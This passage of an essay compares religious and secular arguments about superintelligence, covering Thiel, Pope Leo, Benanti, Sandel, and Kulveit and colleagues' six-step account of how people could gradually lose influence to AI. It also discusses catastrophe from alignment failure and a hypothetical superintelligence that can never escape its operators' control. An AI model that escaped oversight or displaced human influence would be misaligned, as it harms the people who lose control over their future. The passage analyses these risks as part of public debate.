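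The Catholic Herald (2026) explains why Thiel thinks invention protects freedom. New technology keeps redistributing power, so no state stays dominant for long. If fear stops people from inventing things, one power can establish itself permanently. This may be true of many technologies, but if the dominance doctrine is right, whoever builds superintelligence first would become the single world power Thiel wants to avoid.

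Thiel doesn't dismiss the danger of catastrophe. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things, he and Sam Wolfe ask "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and answer "Neither". They discuss *Watchmen*, a comic in which a billionaire fakes an alien attack, killing millions, to frighten the United States and the Soviet Union into forming a world government. They also recall *One World or None?*, a 1946 film which argued that only worldwide control of atomic energy could save humanity. They hope instead for new technologies and "strange new possibilities".

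History partly supports them, since humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for eighty years without a world government. But it had help from treaties such as START I, which let each superpower inspect the other's bases. A limited agreement between rivals can reduce a danger without merging them into one state. MIRI's draft treaty is less limited because it would threaten even non-members with force, so Thiel's criticism applies more to it than to most arms control.

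Dean Ball's objection to the power a worldwide ban would need is nearly the same as Thiel's argument, without the theology. The religious version raises the stakes, but it also makes compromise harder. Lichtenberg (2026) objects in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that nobody can discuss the design of a regulation in good faith if regulators serve the Antichrist. He adds that the theory suits Thiel's investments, because Thiel has backed many AI companies and Palantir benefits from weak oversight. Those investments are a reason to examine Thiel's argument carefully, but they don't refute it, since Ball's version would be just as strong if Thiel had no investments.

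Other Christians disagree about Thiel. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* sympathises with his view that fear of disaster makes people vulnerable to a man who promises safety. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* complains that he turns the Gospel into a tool for geopolitical analysis. The Washington Stand's *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (2026), which partly agrees with Thiel, reports that Catholic universities in Rome hurried to distance themselves when he repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026. Yudkowsky answered Thiel by appealing to religious authority. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’* quotes him saying that, as he understood it, authorities from several denominations had found Thiel's views incompatible with conventional Christian belief.

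### Building as a religious duty

Thiel argues mainly against those who would stop technology. Religious transhumanists go further and treat technology as part of God's plan. In the nineteenth century, the Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fyodorov taught that humanity had a duty to use science to raise the dead. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, an independent group founded in 2006, hopes for something similar. Its members affirm that scientific knowledge and technological power are "among the means ordained of God" for transforming human beings and the world, including through immortality and resurrection.

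Leo, by contrast, thinks such a transformation can come only through grace. This disagreement is about how God works, so no discovery about AI would settle it. It also doesn't fully determine whether someone would support a halt. The Mormon group's affirmation includes a duty to identify and prepare for the risks of future technology, so a member who thought superintelligence might kill everyone could sign the Statement and still regard a safe superintelligence as a gift from God.

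Few AI developers need a creed like transhumanism to do their work. In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, Camosy (2026) grants that transhumanism has some followers in the industry but thinks many people at AI companies share the Catholic Church's "pro-human" vision.

### Who benefits from fear?

Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, also suspects that powerful people use the fear of catastrophe, but he means the AI companies. In a September 2026 *Wired* interview reported by Infobae, he accused the large AI laboratories of behaving like a cartel and using fear of superintelligence to shield their decisions from the public. If only experts can understand the danger, outsiders seem unqualified to decide what to do about it. Benanti said that ethics cannot belong to a company's board and that "we need democratic regulation".

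Aidan Gomez also used the word "cartel", but he was worried about competition between companies, while Benanti was worried about the lack of public participation. Benanti had made a similar charge to the European Parliament's internal market committee, saying that some companies made apocalyptic announcements to stop politicians from passing laws.

This fits the White House Accord, which the companies can break without legal consequences. It fits Amodei's request to Congress in November less well, since a company that wanted to prevent legislation would be unlikely to ask for a regulator that could block its models. Benanti could still object if the companies wrote most of the law.

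Benanti accepts that superintelligence has real risks. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he asks for broad scientific agreement and clear public consent before anyone develops it. He thinks a serious danger gives the public more right to decide. This is compatible with Green's respect for the people who build AI, because a government can trust engineers about what their systems can do without letting them choose which systems society will have.

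Benanti and Thiel both warn that fear can concentrate power, and both draw on Christian sources, but they recommend opposite remedies. Benanti asks for binding international treaties with independent oversight. Thiel sees such treaties as the beginnings of the world government he fears.

### Losing influence without an accident

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, raises a worry like Leo's but bases it on economics and political science. It argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever rebelled.

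1. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in one role after another.
3. Competition makes it costly to keep people in those roles, so organisations replace them even if their leaders dislike the overall result.
4. As institutions need people less, strikes, boycotts and eventually votes lose much of their force.
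5. Losses in one area spread to others. Wealth from AI buys political influence, for example, and AI-made media can persuade voters to accept the change.
6. In the end, people may be unable to reverse course or even to secure what they need to live.

Suppose a law firm charges $100 for a piece of work and spends $60 of that on staff, while a rival can do the same work with AI for $10. The rival can charge $50 and make the same $40 profit. The first firm's partners may value their colleagues, but they will probably have to replace them with AI or close.

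The fourth step is the least certain. Governments funded by oil show how it could happen, since rulers who don't depend on taxing their citizens' work often ignore them. But oil-rich Norway remains a democracy, apparently because its institutions were strong before it found oil. Pensioners are another counterexample. Few of them work, yet governments look after them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on younger workers and soldiers, and nobody knows how long a democracy would last if it depended on neither.

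Leo fears that people will come to see one another as obsolete, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will stop needing people, whatever anyone believes about human worth. Each outcome can reinforce the other, since a society that has no use for most of its members may find it easier to think less of them. Either could also happen without the other, since people might lose all their power but keep their self-respect, or lose the confidence to use legal power they still have.

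Because people would lose influence gradually, Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have and look for ways to protect it. They do not ask for a ban on superintelligence. A ban might not be enough, because systems well short of superintelligence could replace most workers.

### Gifts without a giver

The political philosopher Michael Sandel makes a secular argument about attitudes in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), which criticises parents who would use genetic engineering to give their children superior abilities. He thought the main problem, even if the treatment was safe and everyone could afford it, was the parents' wish to master something they should partly accept. He called the attitude he wanted to preserve "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he borrowed from the theologian William F. May.

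He also worried that parents who could choose a child's traits would be responsible for traits nobody blames them for today, and that successful people would find it easier to think they deserved everything they had. At present, a gifted surgeon has reason to see her talent as partly luck, and so to share some of her income with people who were less lucky.

Sandel points out that people speak of an athlete's gift without assuming that God gave it. They mean that training and effort do not fully explain the athlete's ability. An unbeliever can therefore accept the argument, but not Leo's further claim that every person has equal worth because God made them.

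Sandel was writing about genetics, so his argument needs another step to apply to superintelligence. The promised uses of superintelligence, such as ending ageing and giving people nearly anything they want, would extend human mastery further than any genetic treatment, even though creating such a machine would not in itself redesign anyone's child. Sandel feared a world that left people with "nothing to affirm or behold outside our own will", and an obedient superintelligence could create one by removing most of what people now have to accept.

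The philosopher Frances Kamm replied to Sandel that a bad attitude does not make an act wrong. Curing malaria is not wrong, for example, even if the scientist who does it is vain. This is a strong objection to basing a ban on Sandel's argument, because legislators usually judge people's actions rather than their attitudes. The argument is more useful to someone deciding what to want from AI.

### Five points of comparison

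Sandel and Leo share a column in this table because they differ clearly on only one of its five points, the authority they appeal to.

| | Catastrophe: Yudkowsky and Soares | Lost influence: Kulveit and colleagues | Human limits: Leo and Sandel | World tyranny: Thiel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs protecting | Human survival | People's power over the economy, culture and the state | Human dignity and the acceptance of limits | Freedom from a single world power |
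| Does harm need an accident? | Yes, a failure of alignment | No | No | No, a successful ban could do it |
| Would proof of safety settle the matter? | Mostly | Only if it covered society as well as the machine | No | It would remove one excuse for world government |
| Authority | Reasoning about training and power | Economics and political history | Scripture and Church teaching for Leo, shared moral experience for Sandel | Scripture and political history |
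| What should follow | A worldwide halt | Measure and protect human influence | Leo asks for a slower pace and refusal of some uses, while Sandel asks for restraint in seeking mastery | Keep inventing and resist global control |

The only clear difference between religious and secular arguments is the authority people cite, and that authority doesn't predict their conclusions. Leo and Thiel both rely on scripture, but Leo wants politics strong enough to slow technology down, and Thiel fears that kind of politics. Leo has much more in common with Sandel, whose argument doesn't rely on God.

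It is more useful to sort the arguments by what evidence would change someone's mind than by whether they are religious or secular. A reliable method of alignment would greatly weaken the argument about catastrophe. The argument about lost influence would weaken if wages, tax revenue and voters' influence held up as AI took over more work. No experiment could show that people ought to accept limits, though experience can show what happens to people who lose them. That argument depends on values, which secular people have as much as believers do.

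In *Report from the Vatican*, the secular critic Gary Marcus (2026) calls Leo by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders and fully endorses the five points of Leo's October address. Marcus can do so because the address is about responsibility and human control, and people can support it without sharing Leo's beliefs about grace.

### A superintelligence that is safe and obedient

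Suppose researchers proved, to every expert's satisfaction, that a particular superintelligence would always obey its authorised operators and could never escape their control. Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their main objection. Stuart Russell would have the safety measures he asked for, and Prove would no longer need his biohazard laboratory.

Even with a proof of safety, supporters of the Statement's second condition would want a public vote or some other sign of consent. The proof might not persuade the Americans who told pollsters that nobody should ever develop superintelligence. Moore's response is harder to predict. He called superintelligence immoral, but he was describing machines "that nobody knows how to control". The proof would answer his objection if it was about control, but not if he thinks creating such a machine is wrong in itself.

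Benanti would object more to some uses of superintelligence than to the machine itself. He calls over-delegating critical decisions to AI "morally unacceptable", and he would never let a machine decide to kill someone or take away their liberty. He would still object if a court showed that an obedient superintelligence made fewer mistakes than its judges. Leo would agree about such decisions, and he also says humanity must never be surpassed.

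Kulveit and colleagues would ask whom the machine obeyed. A proof about the machine would not cover its owner. If one company owned it and rented it to every bank, ministry and newspaper, each customer would get exactly the help it requested, but most people could still end up with no work and little say in how society was run.

Thiel's argument should also lead him to worry about an obedient superintelligence, which would be a better tool for a world ruler than any treaty because it could watch everyone and never disobey an order. Reason notes that the columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that Palantir's surveillance technology could serve the Antichrist in this way. The proof would remove the fear that Thiel expects a tyrant to exploit, but it could also give the tyrant the means to rule.

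For Sandel, a machine that always did what people wanted could make matters worse, because it would leave them with less that they had to accept. This objection would grow stronger as developers got better at solving the alignment problem.

Some people would object out of concern for the machine. Benanti rules out rights for AI because he thinks only humans have moral agency, and he doubts that computation alone can produce experience. One reader of his essay replied that it would be unwise to torture something merely because people think it has no soul. Another said Benanti was condemning such beings to eternal slavery. If the superintelligence had feelings, the guarantee of obedience would be the reason to object. The proof of safety would not settle whether it had feelings, because nobody can currently test for them.

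### Is the pursuit itself a religion?

Most people who work on AI do not worship it, so calling the whole field a religion is at best an analogy. Still, people who expect superintelligence often sound religious when they speak of a being far wiser than humans, the end of death and a moment after which nothing will be the same. The engineer Anthony Levandowski registered a church, Way of the Future, to promote the worship of a godhead based on AI.

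Critics compare both sides to religion. Newport, in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, welcomes a more modest tone from technology executives and tells them to "leave the religion to the Pope". Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that in 2023 and 2024 the least sensible people warning about AI used language reminiscent of religion and demanded extreme action without enough evidence. He thinks this caused a backlash and polarised the subject politically.

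The usual reply is that a prediction can sound religious and still be true. One example is Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, published in 1626, which describes an island whose researchers prolong life and build flying machines and submarines. In their essay, Thiel and Wolfe read it as a blueprint for the Antichrist's empire. A century after Bacon, Jonathan Swift mocked such hopes with a scientist who tries to extract sunbeams from cucumbers. Engineers still went on to build aeroplanes and submarines, and whether Bacon's vision was religious had no bearing on whether they could.

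Every prophecy of the end of the world has failed so far, but this is a weaker reason to doubt warnings about AI than a sceptic might think, because nobody would have survived to record one that came true. Most prophets also gave no mechanism that others could examine, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares set out premises that researchers can test, at least in part.

Still, the comparison can reveal possible biases in the people making the predictions. Someone who hopes for immortality from AI has a motive to believe it is near, and someone whose friends all expect doom may find it hard to change their mind. Outsiders can reasonably ask what evidence would persuade either of them. Daniel Kokotajlo has given a good answer by making forecasts that others can check.

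The Vatican's charge of idolatry is different because it would still apply if the companies' predictions about superintelligence came true. A superintelligence that cured diseases and answered every question would attract more devotion than a statue that did nothing, so a believer who objects to putting a human creation in God's place would have more reason to worry.
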